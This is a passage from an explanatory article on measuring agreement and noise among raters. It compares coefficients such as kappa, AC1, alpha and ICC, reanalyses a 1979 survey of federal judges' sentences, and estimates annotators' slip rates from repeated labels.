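Prevalence also has little effect on kappa until it is quite lopsided. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends switching to a measure such as AC1 once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. But for raters who each misclassify 10% of items, kappa at 60% is 0.63, close to its maximum of 0.64. It falls to 0.53 when 80% of items are in one category and to 0.39 at 90%.

Kappa and AC1 can move in opposite directions in real data. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) measured agreement among four AI systems that looked for debt thresholds in companies' annual filings. A change in the rule for which documents counted brought the share of positive labels closer to one half, and kappa rose while AC1 fell for all six pairs of systems. The changes were small, at most 0.016, but the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether agreement had improved.

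Because kappa depends on prevalence, it also depends on how researchers choose their items. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that non-random sampling can substantially bias estimates of agreement. The raters above would have a kappa of 0.39 in their ordinary work, but 0.64 if a researcher picked equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items to get enough of the rare ones.

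In the example, percent agreement stays at 82% and Bennett's S at 0.64 only because raters make mistakes equally often on true "yes" and true "no" items. If they instead missed 20% of the true "yes" items and wrongly said "yes" to 5% of the true "no" items, they would agree on 79% of items when half were truly "yes" and on 88% when a tenth were. Two people who never make mistakes but hold different views about 18% of the items would also agree 82% of the time.

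### Ordered categories

So far every disagreement has counted the same. That makes sense for unordered categories, but on a scale of low, medium and high risk, confusing low with high is worse than confusing low with medium. Weighted kappa gives larger differences more weight. With linear weights, the penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps between two labels. With quadratic weights, it grows with the square of that number. On a three-point scale, a one-step difference costs half as much as a two-step difference under linear weights and a quarter as much under quadratic weights. The formula has the same form as alpha:

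weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted expected disagreement)

Suppose that two raters each label 35 items low, 30 medium and 35 high, and disagree on 20 of the 100. If all 20 disagreements are one step apart, the observed disagreement under quadratic weights is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The expected disagreement is 0.35, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.05/0.35 = 0.86. If all 20 are between low and high, the observed disagreement is 0.20 and weighted kappa is 0.43.

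| | All 20 disagreements are one step apart | All 20 are between low and high |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Linear weights | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The weights can change the result as much as the raters do, so researchers should choose them in advance and report them. *PrivDev* (2026), which maps types of data found in software to a privacy vocabulary, uses quadratic weights for alpha and AC2, the weighted version of AC1. *ragR* uses linear weights for kappa and AC2. Quadratic weights bring kappa close to the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability for numerical scores.

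### Missing ratings and multiple labels

In large annotation projects, raters rarely all label every item. Cohen's kappa needs a label from both raters for each item, and Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any item that has at least two ratings. An item with more ratings forms more pairs of ratings, but alpha gives each pair less weight so that every rating counts equally. Alpha excludes items with only one rating because there is nothing to compare it with.

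This is only safe if the missing ratings are unrelated to the answers. If raters skip the items they find hard, the remaining items are easier and alpha will be too high. Researchers should also distinguish a missing rating from an answer such as "can't tell". If raters could choose that answer, it is a judgment and may need its own category.

Some tasks allow several labels per item. One way to measure agreement is to treat each possible label as a separate yes/no question, but this counts two raters as agreeing on every label that neither used. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in sentences from news articles. For one sentence, the first annotator chose two types that neither of the others chose. Agreement on the sentence was still 89%, because most of the 31 types didn't apply and all three annotators left them out. Adding more irrelevant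 types to the list would raise it further. Shared omissions do matter in some tasks, such as when engineers check an aircraft against a list of possible defects, but only if they considered every defect on the list.

Menzner and Leidner show that the overall coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for the separate labels, so choosing a coefficient also implicitly sets how much each label counts. Coefficients that estimate chance agreement from pooled rates, such as Fleiss' kappa, give very rare and very common labels little weight, while AC1 gives them more. Projects where a rare label matters most should therefore report agreement on that label separately.

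### Spans and boxes

When annotators mark passages in a text or draw boxes on an image, they also decide how many items there are. Kappa doesn't fit this task well because nobody can count all the passages that both annotators left unmarked. For text, James describes a common solution, which is to treat one annotator's spans as predictions and the other's as correct answers, then compute the F1 score. F1 is twice the number of matching spans divided by the total number of spans the two annotators marked. If one marks ten names, the other marks eight, and six are identical, F1 is 12/18 = 0.67. The result is the same whichever annotator's spans count as correct. F1 doesn't correct for chance, and with exact matching, a span that is one word too long counts as a complete miss.

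For images, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, propose matching the objects first and then computing alpha. Their method, KαLOS, measures how much two boxes overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two ten-by-ten boxes, one shifted sideways by two units, share 80 square units and cover 120, a score of 0.67. To decide what score counts as a match, they compare boxes that different people drew on the same image with boxes from different images, which can overlap only by chance. They set the cutoff at the score that is equally likely in the two groups.

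The matched boxes form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each object. Each cell holds the label the rater gave the object. If a rater was assigned the image but drew nothing there, the cell is marked "no object", and this counts as a disagreement. If the rater was not assigned the image, the cell is blank and is left out of the calculation of alpha. The score for a dataset is the average alpha across its images.

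Nobody knows the correct amount of agreement in a real dataset, so Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst tested the method on artificial annotations, with errors based on how real annotators differ. The score fell steadily as they added more error. It also depends on the cutoff, because a rough outline counts as a missed object under a stricter one. Researchers should therefore report the cutoff along with the score.

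### Choosing a coefficient and reporting it

The form of the data rules out many of the options:

| Data | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters label every item; categories have no order | Scott's pi, or Cohen's kappa if the raters' rates are similar |
| Three or more ratings per item, the same number for each | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Some ratings are missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
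| Ordered categories | Weighted kappa for two raters; alpha with ordered distances for more |
| Several labels per item | Alpha with a distance between sets of labels, plus results for each label |
| Spans of text | F1 |
| Boxes or outlines | Alpha after matching the objects |

Krippendorff's alpha is a sensible default because it covers most of these cases and isn't higher for raters who use the labels at different rates. AC1 is better reported alongside alpha than in place of it, because raters who pay no attention to the items can still get a high value. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before seeing the results, and to report at least one alternative to show how much the conclusion depends on that choice. Researchers who choose afterwards may be tempted to pick whichever value looks best.

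Researchers should report percent agreement alongside whichever coefficient they choose. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that percent agreement is closer to what a doctor needs to know, which is how likely a colleague is to give the same diagnosis. It gives two examples in which rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 X-rays, but kappa is higher in the one where fewer patients appear to be getting worse. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement next to alpha and kappa because AI models that judge safety sometimes give nearly every response the same label. Percent agreement then helps show whether a low coefficient reflects real inconsistency.

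The marginal totals (how often each rater used each label) show both skewed prevalence and rater bias, and readers can use them to calculate other coefficients. Yet many papers report a kappa-type coefficient without accounting for imbalance between the categories, according to an analysis of 591 language datasets that James cites.

Agreement per category shows where the disagreement lies. Positive agreement is twice the number of items that both raters call "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" labels from the two raters. (This is the same formula as F1.) Negative agreement is the equivalent for "no". In the skewed set, positive agreement is 150/170, or 88%, and negative agreement is 10/30, or 33%. In other words, when one rater says "no", the other usually disagrees. The full set of figures separates cases that percent agreement can't tell apart:

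| | Balanced set | Skewed set | Skewed set, all disagreements one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| "Yes" labels from A and B | 50 and 50 | 85 and 85 | 95 and 75 |
| Positive agreement | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Negative agreement | 80% | 33% | 33% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

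With three or more categories, researchers can also compute a kappa for each one by comparing it with all the others combined. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which extends Fleiss' kappa to items with more than one category, recommends always checking these values, because an overall coefficient can hide low agreement on a single category. With only two categories, they add nothing, because comparing "yes" with "no" is the same as comparing "no" with "yes".

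## Splitting variation in numerical ratings into its sources

When raters give numbers, such as years in prison or marks out of ten, researchers can measure the size of each disagreement and trace it to its source. The usual model takes the four parts of a score described earlier and adds the average of all the scores, known as the grand mean:

score = grand mean + item + rater + rater-by-item + occasion residual

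The item effect is an item's average score minus the grand mean, and the rater effect is a rater's average score minus the grand mean. Adding both effects to the grand mean predicts the rater's average score for that item. The rater-by-item effect is the rater's actual average for the item minus this prediction. The occasion residual is one particular score minus that actual average. As before, variation in the rater effect is level noise, variation in the rater-by-item effect is stable pattern noise, and variation in the occasion residual is occasion noise.

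Suppose two raters score two items on two occasions:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3, then 5 | 9, then 7 | 6 |
| Rater B | 9, then 7 | 7, then 9 | 8 |
| Item's average | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The grand mean is 7. Rater A's average and item 1's average are each one point below it, so A's predicted score on item 1 is 5. A's two scores for the item average 4, so the rater-by-item effect is −1. The first score is one point below that average (3 = 7 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1), and the second is one point above it (5 = 7 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1). The other six scores break down in the same way, with each source adding or subtracting one point.

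The variance from each source is the average of its squared effects, which is 1 in every case here. These add up to a total variance of 4. Only the last three sources are noise, so the noise has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Standard deviations can't be added in the same way, since 1 + 1 + 1 would give 3 instead of 1.7. Wahid and colleagues give the book's version of this rule, system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where pattern noise includes occasion noise.

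Because the sources add as squares, the largest one has a disproportionate effect on the total. If level noise is 3 points and occasion noise is 1, the total is 3.2. Eliminating occasion noise would only reduce it to 3.

It's easy to mistake real differences among items for noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* first defines pattern noise as the standard deviation of the items' average labels, which is the spread of the item effects. In its example, annotators agree perfectly that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, yet this "pattern noise" is 0.49. The paper acknowledges the problem and adds a second measure, which takes the standard deviation of each item's labels and then the standard deviation of those figures. This measure is zero when everyone agrees, but also when the annotators split evenly on every item, because all the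 items then have the same spread. Subtracting the rater and item effects from each label, as in the model above, avoids both problems.

### From mean squares to variance components

The one-point effects describe those eight scores. Researchers usually want to know how much raters in general would differ on items in general, and the raw effects are misleading for that purpose. Rater B's average is two points higher than Rater A's, but part of that gap may come from how they happened to respond to these items on those days.

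Analysis of variance corrects for this. For each source, the researcher squares the effect in every score, adds up the squares, and divides the sum by the degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons the data allow. The result is the mean square. In the example, the sum of squares is 8 for each source. Two raters allow one comparison, as do two items, so each of these sources has one degree of freedom. The rater-by-item effects also have one, and the occasion residuals have four, one for each pair of repeated scores.

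| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What the mean square estimates | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 8 | 1 | 8 | occasion + 2 × rater-by-item + 4 × item | 0 |
| Rater | 8 | 1 | 8 | occasion + 2 × rater-by-item + 4 × rater | 0 |
| Rater-by-item | 8 | 1 | 8 | occasion + 2 × rater-by-item | 3 |
| Occasion | 8 | 4 | 2 | occasion | 2 |

Each multiplier is the number of scores in the corresponding average, which is two for each combination of rater and item and four for each rater or item. The last column is calculated from the bottom up. Occasion noise has a variance of 2, the rater-by-item component is (8 − 2) / 2 = 3, and the rater component is (8 − 8) / 4 = 0.

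So the estimate of level noise is zero, even though B scored two points higher on average. With only two items, stable pattern noise and occasion noise of this size could produce that gap between equally severe raters. Two raters and two items provide almost no information about differences in severity, so the zero doesn't show that A and B are equally severe. Estimates from small studies can even be negative, and researchers usually report those as zero. As the numbers of raters and items grow, the correction shrinks and the estimates become more stable.

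### Intraclass correlations

An intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures the reliability of numerical scores as the share of their variance that comes from differences among the items. Researchers calculate it from the variance components, and the main choice is whether to count level noise in the total:

absolute-agreement ICC = item / (item + rater + rater-by-item + occasion)

consistency ICC = item / (item + rater-by-item + occasion)

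Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out the standard versions in 1979:

| Version | Who rates the items | What counts as noise |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | Different raters for each item | Every difference between ratings of the same item |
| ICC(2,1) | The same raters for every item, drawn from a wider group | Level, stable pattern and occasion noise |
| ICC(3,1) | The same raters for every item, and no others are of interest | Stable pattern and occasion noise |

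The second number in the brackets means that the figure is for a single rating. Each version has a counterpart for the average of several ratings, which is higher because averaging cancels out part of the noise. If a paper reports only "the ICC", readers can't tell whether level noise counted or whether the figure applies to one rating or an average.

Absolute agreement is the right choice when the number itself has consequences, as a prison term does. Consistency is enough when only the order of the items matters and the same raters score all of them. If one member of a panel scores all ten job candidates two points lower, the ranking stays the same. But if different panels score different candidates, a strict panel can change the ranking, so the measure has to include level noise.

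An ordinary correlation (Pearson's *r*) misses level noise. Suppose one rater gives five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 1, although the raters always differ by three points. The consistency ICC is also 1, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.36. The correlation also ignores differences in how widely raters spread their scores. If the second rater had given 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation would still be 1, but the consistency ICC would fall to 0.80.

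All these ratios depend on the items as well as the raters. If the noise has a variance of 3 and the items have a variance of 9, the absolute-agreement ICC is 9/12, or 0.75. If the same raters then judge a more uniform set of items with a variance of 1, the ICC falls to 1/4, or 0.25, even though the noise still has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Kappa depends on prevalence in a similar way.

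The effect matters wherever someone has already screened the items. Arbuzov lists it among the known patterns of peer review, where reviewers can agree less after an earlier selection because the remaining proposals are closer in quality. A funder that saw reliability fall after introducing a first-round screen might conclude that its second-round reviewers had become careless. It could check by comparing the noise in points before and after, which would be unchanged if the screen alone caused the fall. Studies of inconsistency should therefore report the variance components, or their square roots in the original units, next to any ICC.

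### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed, extends this approach to any number of sources. It treats the raters and occasions in a study as samples from all those that could have produced a score, and estimates how well the observed score generalizes to that wider set. Each source is called a "facet". A study of exam marking might have facets for examiners, questions and marking sessions.

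Adding facets can split the occasion residual further. A rater may be stricter about every item on a bad day, or every rater may find an item more impressive the second time. Neither happened in the example of Raters A and B, where each rater and each item had the same average on both occasions. These effects can be large in real data, and a model without terms for them leaves them in the residual.

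In this theory, a generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study uses them to predict how noisy scores would be under other arrangements. Suppose level, stable pattern and occasion noise each have a variance of 1, so a single score has a noise variance of 3. Averaging two scores given by the same rater at different times halves only the occasion part, which leaves 2.5. Averaging one score from each of two raters halves all three parts, which leaves 1.5. Reliability in each case is again a ratio. The "generalizability coefficient" corresponds to consistency, and the "index of dependability" corresponds to absolute agreement.

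Arbuzov notes that decision studies can show the effect of changing the raters at one stage, but they don't track errors through a series of stages. If the same interviewer screens applicants and later sits on the final panel, that interviewer's lasting preferences count twice.

### The 1981 sentencing study

The survey of federal judges by Clancy and colleagues shows how the method works on a large scale. Between September and November 1979, professional interviewers visited 264 federal district judges in their chambers or courthouse offices for about 90 minutes each. The judges sentenced sixteen invented offenders, and the analysis of prison terms includes 208 of the judges.

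Each case was a card with seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether the offender pleaded guilty or went to trial, the amount of money, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organization. Every fact took one of two values. For example, offenders had either no previous arrests or twelve arrests and four convictions, and the sum was either below $1,000 or above $100,000. Judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine, and they had to state the time the offender should actually serve.

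The average prison term was 84 months, or seven years. Bank robbery raised it by 33 months and a long record by 21, while fraud and a clean record lowered it by the same amounts. Together with the effects of the other facts, these imply average sentences from about one year for the mildest case to about fourteen for the harshest.

Clancy and colleagues attribute 45% of the variation in prison terms to the case, 21% to the judge and 34% to interactions. Their mean squares make it possible to convert these shares into years:

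| Source | Mean square (years²) | Variance component | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 3,316 | (3,316 − 12) / 208 = 15.9 | 4.0 years |
| Judge | 116 | (116 − 12) / 16 = 6.5 | 2.5 years |
| Judge-by-case and occasion | 12 | 12 | 3.5 years |

The divisor is the number of sentences in each average, which is 16 for a judge and 208 for a case. The judges' averages had a variance of 116/16, or 7.25. Case-specific reactions would have produced a variance of 12/16, or 0.75, even if all the judges had been equally severe. Subtracting that leaves 6.5 for differences in severity.

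Level noise was therefore about 2.5 years. A defendant who moved from a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average to one who was one standard deviation more severe could expect about five more years in prison. After accounting for each judge's general severity, sentences in any particular case still had a spread of 3.5 years.

The case accounts for 15.9 of the total variance of 34.4, so the absolute-agreement ICC for one judge's sentence is 0.46. The consistency ICC, which leaves out differences in the judges' general severity, is 0.57. Both figures depend on the deliberately contrasting facts on the cards. If a real court's cases varied half as much, with a standard deviation of two years, and the judges were just as noisy, the absolute-agreement ICC would be 0.18.

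### What the interaction term contains

Clancy and colleagues say the 34% combines differences in how judges respond to particular facts with the ways facts change one another's effects for the average judge. In their example of facts interacting, pleading guilty rather than going to trial went with a shorter average sentence for accomplices (5.6 years against 6.7) but a slightly longer one for principals (8.0 against 7.6).

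However, their numbers show that such effects belong to the 45%. The sum of squares for the case is 49,735 and the mean square is 3,316, so they divided by 15. Sixteen case averages allow 15 independent comparisons, so this term already contains every difference between the averages, including those that come from combinations of facts. The 34% therefore contains only judge-by-case differences and occasion noise, and disparity between judges accounts for 21% + 34%, or 55%, of the variation in prison terms.

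Each judge saw each case once, so the analysis of variance can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise, but the breakdown by individual facts allows a rough split. The judges' differing responses to six of the facts, above all to the type of crime, make up the 22.8% mentioned earlier. The remaining 11% or so has a mean square of about 6.7 and contains occasion noise along with any lasting reactions to particular combinations of facts. If occasion noise was about the same in every case, its standard deviation was at most about 2.6 years, the square root of 6.7. Stable pattern noise was at least about 2.3 years, the square root of 12 − 6.7.

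These limits apply only to fluctuations from one card to the next. Each judge sentenced all sixteen offenders in one interview, so a bad mood lasting the whole session would have raised every sentence and made the judge look severe by temperament. Some of the 2.5 years of level noise may therefore be occasion noise.

*Noise* says that noise is "mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions", as quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in a review for Econlib. The sentencing data seem consistent with this, since 12 of the 18.5 units of noise variance lie outside the judges' general severity. However, they don't show that lasting differences over particular cases were larger than lasting differences in severity. The 12 units include occasion noise, and stable pattern noise could account for as little as 5.3 of them, which is less than the 6.5 for level noise.

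The split between level and pattern noise also depends on the scale. The model assumes that a severe judge adds the same number of years to every sentence, but a judge might instead add a percentage. A judge who gives 50% more than average would turn two years into three and twelve into eighteen. This judge would average 3.5 years above the norm across all the cases, but would be one year above it in the first case and six in the second. Those departures from 3.5 would count as pattern noise, although they come from a single tendency. If all the differences in severity were proportional, they would explain only about a sixth of the case-specific variance in the study. Analyzing the logarithms of the sentences would be a more direct check, although cases with no prison time would need special handling.

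### Comparison with the figures in *Noise*

According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book *Noise* reports an average sentence of seven years in the same study, with a standard deviation of 3.4 years. That is smaller than the spread implied by the mean squares, which give a total noise variance of 6.5 + 12 = 18.5, or a standard deviation of 4.3 years.

The method of averaging could explain much of the gap. The mean-square calculation averages the variances of the sixteen cases and then takes the square root. Averaging the sixteen standard deviations instead gives a lower number whenever some cases produce more disagreement than others. For example, standard deviations of 1 and 7 average 4, but their variances, 1 and 49, average 25, whose square root is 5. Judges had far more room to disagree about a serious robbery than about a minor fraud. If the spread in each case had been proportional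 to its average sentence, the sixteen standard deviations would have averaged about 3.8. For the figure to be 3.4, either the spreads were more uneven than that or the calculation differed in some other way. SuperSummary does not describe the calculation.

Another published figure fits the lower standard deviation, 3.4 years. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman et al., 2021) reports that the average difference between two randomly chosen judges is more than 3.5 years. When judgments follow a bell curve, the average gap between two of them is about 1.13 standard deviations, which is 3.8 years for a standard deviation of 3.4 and 4.9 years for one of 4.3. An average gap calculated separately for each case would follow the average standard deviation, as the explanation above predicts.

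Neither number is very informative about the extremes. In an interview with the bank UBS, Kahneman said that sentences for the same case could run from 15 days to 15 years. A few extreme sentences have a large effect on the variance, because the calculation squares their distance from the average.

### What the judges disagreed about

Prison terms were the part of the sentence on which the facts of the case had the most influence. Clancy and colleagues ran the same analysis on the other decisions:

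| Decision | Case | Judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The 1% for supervision reflects an average across judges. Some judges could be adding supervision to prison while others use it instead of prison, and the effects of the case would then cancel out. Most of the interaction for fines came from the amount of money involved, which mattered much more to some judges than to others.

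To put the three penalties on one scale, Clancy and colleagues also asked the judges how severe they considered nine combinations of prison, supervision and fine. They used each judge's answers to convert each of that judge's sentences into a single severity score. On this measure, the judge accounted for 65% of the variation and the case for 20%. In a further analysis, they linked 39% of the variation to differences in how severe judges thought a given sentence was, and 16% to differences in how harsh their sentences actually were.

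Two judges who agree about how serious a crime is could therefore impose very different sentences just because one considers three years a heavy penalty and the other a light one. The 65% figure needs caution, though, because it includes differences in how judges used the seven-point rating scale, and a number of them found it hard to rate a sentence without knowing the crime.

Beliefs about punishment, political ideology, region and other such factors explained about 40% of the variation in judges' average prison terms among the 116 who were asked all the relevant questions. Judges in the South and those who put more weight on keeping offenders off the streets gave longer terms, while those who called themselves liberal gave shorter ones. The 40% is probably too high, because the method selected the predictors that happened to fit this group best. Even so, much of the level noise seems to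 have reflected settled views.

The judges' aims for each sentence also varied. Clancy and colleagues asked each judge for the main goal in four of the sixteen cases, which produced 923 answers:

| Main goal | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| General deterrence (discouraging other people) | 33% |
| Special deterrence (discouraging this offender) | 22% |
| Incapacitation (keeping the offender off the streets) | 19% |
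| Rehabilitation | 15% |
| Retribution | 11% |

According to their text, most judges named the same goal in three cases, and that goal was always general deterrence. Their table shows a fourth case, in which 55% chose rehabilitation for a young first-time offender who had pleaded guilty to a small fraud. Even in that case, 36% chose one of the two kinds of deterrence.

The evidence linking judges' goals to their sentences is weaker than the evidence that judges disagree about goals. Clancy and colleagues found significant differences in prison terms in half of the cases, but their count included results at the 20% level, a lenient standard under which about three of sixteen tests would be significant by chance. The judges also named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have picked a goal to fit the sentence. In the variance analysis, the effects of differing goals count as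 level and pattern noise, whether or not the differences are errors.

### How far the invented cases can be trusted

A card with seven facts gives judges much less information than a real case, and Clancy and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise measures of disparity in actual sentences. Judges with more information might have agreed more, though Clancy and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that judges and parole officials base decisions on no more than about five factors. More information could also increase disagreement by giving judges more to weigh differently.

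Two checks support the estimated effects of the facts. Later in the interview, the judges directly rated how much each fact should matter, and these ratings closely matched the facts' effects on their sentences, with some correlations above 0.9. The ranking of four facts by importance also largely matched the ranking from a separate analysis of real sentences, with the offender's record first in both. The checks provide little evidence about whether the noise estimates of 2.5 and 3.5 years are correct.

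Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist at Cambridge, raises a different objection to surveys of this kind in an article by the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. A busy judge with nothing at stake may answer carelessly, so the researcher may mistake inattention for inconsistency. But random carelessness would mostly add to the 3.5-year case-specific spread. It would largely average out over sixteen sentences, so it can't easily explain apparently lasting differences of 2.5 years between the judges' averages.

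For a more realistic test, *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) used a Polish exam for aspiring judges. All 232 candidates received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write a judgment. Their careers depended on the result. 54% gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Candidates who chose the same type of penalty often disagreed about its size, with prison terms ranging from a few months to several years.

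So short descriptions and low stakes probably don't fully explain the disagreement among the American judges. But the Polish candidates were at the start of their careers, and experienced judges might agree more. Each candidate also sentenced only one offender, so Uhl and Pickett could measure the total spread for that case but not how much of it came from differences in candidates' general severity, reactions to this particular offender, or chance on the day of the exam.

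## Measuring how far one rater repeats their own judgments

The 1981 survey couldn't measure occasion noise directly, which requires giving raters the same items again. For categories, the simplest measure is repeat agreement, the share of items a rater labels the same way both times.

Kappa corrects repeat agreement for chance in the same way as it corrects agreement between two raters. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), a paper on firearms examiners, gives an invented example in which a rater sorts 100 items into three categories twice, putting 10, 50 and 40 items in them each time. Sorting at random in those proportions would repeat 42% of the choices, so repeating 88% gives a kappa of 0.79.

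For numerical ratings, researchers often report the correlation between rounds or the average change. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) asked annotators how confident they were that an image came from a video of a particular event, such as a wedding. Five months later, five of the annotators each rated 60 images again, and the average rank correlation with their first ratings was 0.79. A correlation would not show whether an annotator had become more confident about every image.

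An average change is easier to read but can make inconsistency look small. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators' repeated ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the question. The paper calls this high stability. But if every change was a single point, an average of 0.33 means a third of the ratings changed.

### From repeat agreement to a slip rate

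Suppose a rater has a settled answer to every yes/no item but sometimes records the other one, through haste, a misreading or a wrong click. The slip rate *e* is the probability of doing so. Assume that slips are independent and equally likely whether the settled answer is "yes" or "no". As in the earlier example of two raters who each made mistakes 10% of the time, the two labels match when neither is a slip or both are. Repeat agreement *a* is therefore

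*a* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)

Solving for the slip rate gives

*e* = (1 − √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

| Slip rate | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 15% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |

When slips are rare, a rater's slip rate is about half the share of labels that change between rounds, because a slip in either round can cause a change.

With more than two categories, the estimated slip rate also depends on which wrong categories the rater chooses. The pathologists described earlier gave a slide the same class as before 67% of the time. Their slip rate would be 19% if their slips were spread evenly over the other four classes, and 21% if slips on a given slide were always to the same wrong class. Both figures include as slips any real changes of opinion over the eight months or more.

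A slip rate can help show whether someone's apparent mistakes reflect what they really think. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, studied choices between lotteries, including some choices where one lottery was clearly better. They illustrate their method with invented participants who face two versions of such a choice in each of 20 blocks of questions. One of them, Jane, picks the worse lottery 13 times out of 40. Her two answers conflict in nine blocks, which implies a slip rate of 34%. At that rate, someone who always preferred the better lottery would pick the worse one both times in about two blocks (20 × 0.34²). Jane does so in two, so she may simply be careless.

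Joe picks the worse lottery 12 times. His answers conflict in only four blocks, so his slip rate is about 11%. At that rate, slips alone would rarely produce even one block with two bad choices, but he makes two bad choices in four other blocks. Joe therefore seems to have preferred the worse lottery for part of the study. Birnbaum and Bahra suggest that he may have learned to choose better as he went along.

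### The hate speech study

In the hate speech study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 22 bilingual annotators each labelled 96 short texts twice. On average, they gave the same label both times for 74.5% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.49. If all the changes were slips, the slip rate was 15%.

Raters saw half of the texts in the other language the second time, English instead of German or the reverse. Agreement between their first and second ratings was 76.9% for the translated texts and 72.3% for the others, so translation doesn't explain the inconsistency. The researchers had expected translation to lower consistency, since earlier work suggested that offensive words have less force in a second language.

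The slip rate is only a rough estimate. Annotators differed so much that the average agreement in a sample of 22 could easily be seven points too high or too low, which corresponds to slip rates from about 10% to 20%. The formula also underestimates the average slip rate because raters slip more on some items than others. In an extreme case, they might repeat themselves on 99% of the easy half of the texts and answer at random on the hard half. Their repeat agreement would still be 74.5%, but their average slip rate would be 25%.

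Labels chosen by majority vote were steadier, staying the same for 88.4% of the texts (kappa 0.77), because one person's slip rarely changes the outcome of a vote. But if all 22 annotators had shared the same settled answers and slipped 15% of the time, the majority would almost never have changed. It changed on about 11 texts, so either the vote on those texts was already close or some annotators had changed their minds.

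Experts can be more consistent. The researchers cite an earlier study of abusive language in which experts who worked under closer supervision reached a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier labels. The higher agreement could reflect expertise, supervision or an easier set of items.

The most consistent annotator's repeat agreement, 91.6%, implies a slip rate of about 4%. The lowest figure, 20.0%, doesn't fit the slip model, because the formula allows no value below 50%. Agreement reaches that minimum when the slip rate is 50%, and the annotator is in effect tossing a coin. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 20.0%, because over 96 texts a coin-tosser's agreement would usually land within ten points of 50%.

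This annotator changed 80% of their labels, so they must have answered differently in some systematic way. They probably didn't mix up the two answers throughout one round, because they passed the attention checks. But the checks were all clear examples of hate speech, so someone who called almost everything hateful in one round and only the worst texts hateful in the other would have passed both times. Without this annotator, the average repeat agreement would be 77% and the slip rate 13%.

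### Separating slips from changes of mind

Labels that change mostly in one direction between rounds suggest that something other than slips is involved. If a rater's slip rate stays the same, about as many labels should go from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes", because the slip behind each change is equally likely to have happened in either round. Birnbaum and Bahra describe a hypothetical participant, Jake, whose answers conflict in 16 of 20 blocks, 14 times in one direction and twice in the other. The slip model doesn't fit Jake's answers, because the changes are mostly in one direction and affect more than half of the blocks.

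When an annotator's changes go mostly in one direction, the cause may be a stricter or looser standard, learning, or a shift in what people find offensive. Greater carelessness in one round can also cause this. If a tenth of the items are truly "yes" and the rate of accidental mislabelling rises from 5% to 20% for both labels, the share labelled "yes" rises from 14% to 26%, even though the annotator hasn't changed their mind about any item. Researchers can also create the pattern by accident if they repeat only the items that an annotator first called hateful, because every change must then be toward "not hateful".

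Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so an even balance between them doesn't rule out changes of mind. Repeating items at both short and long intervals provides a better test. In Birnbaum and Bahra's experiments, participants attended two sessions a week apart and answered similar or identical questions several times in each. Birnbaum and Bahra assume that preferences stay the same within a block of questions but may change between blocks, so they use conflicting answers within a block to measure slips.

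Suppose raters repeat 82% of their labels within a session, which implies a slip rate of 10%, but only 70% after three months. If a rater has changed their mind about a yes/no item, the two recorded labels match only when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens 18% of the time. If *c* is the share of items on which raters have changed their minds, then

0.70 = 0.82(1 − *c*) + 0.18*c*

This gives *c* = 0.19. If raters remembered some of their answers within the session, the true slip rate is higher and fewer of them changed their minds.

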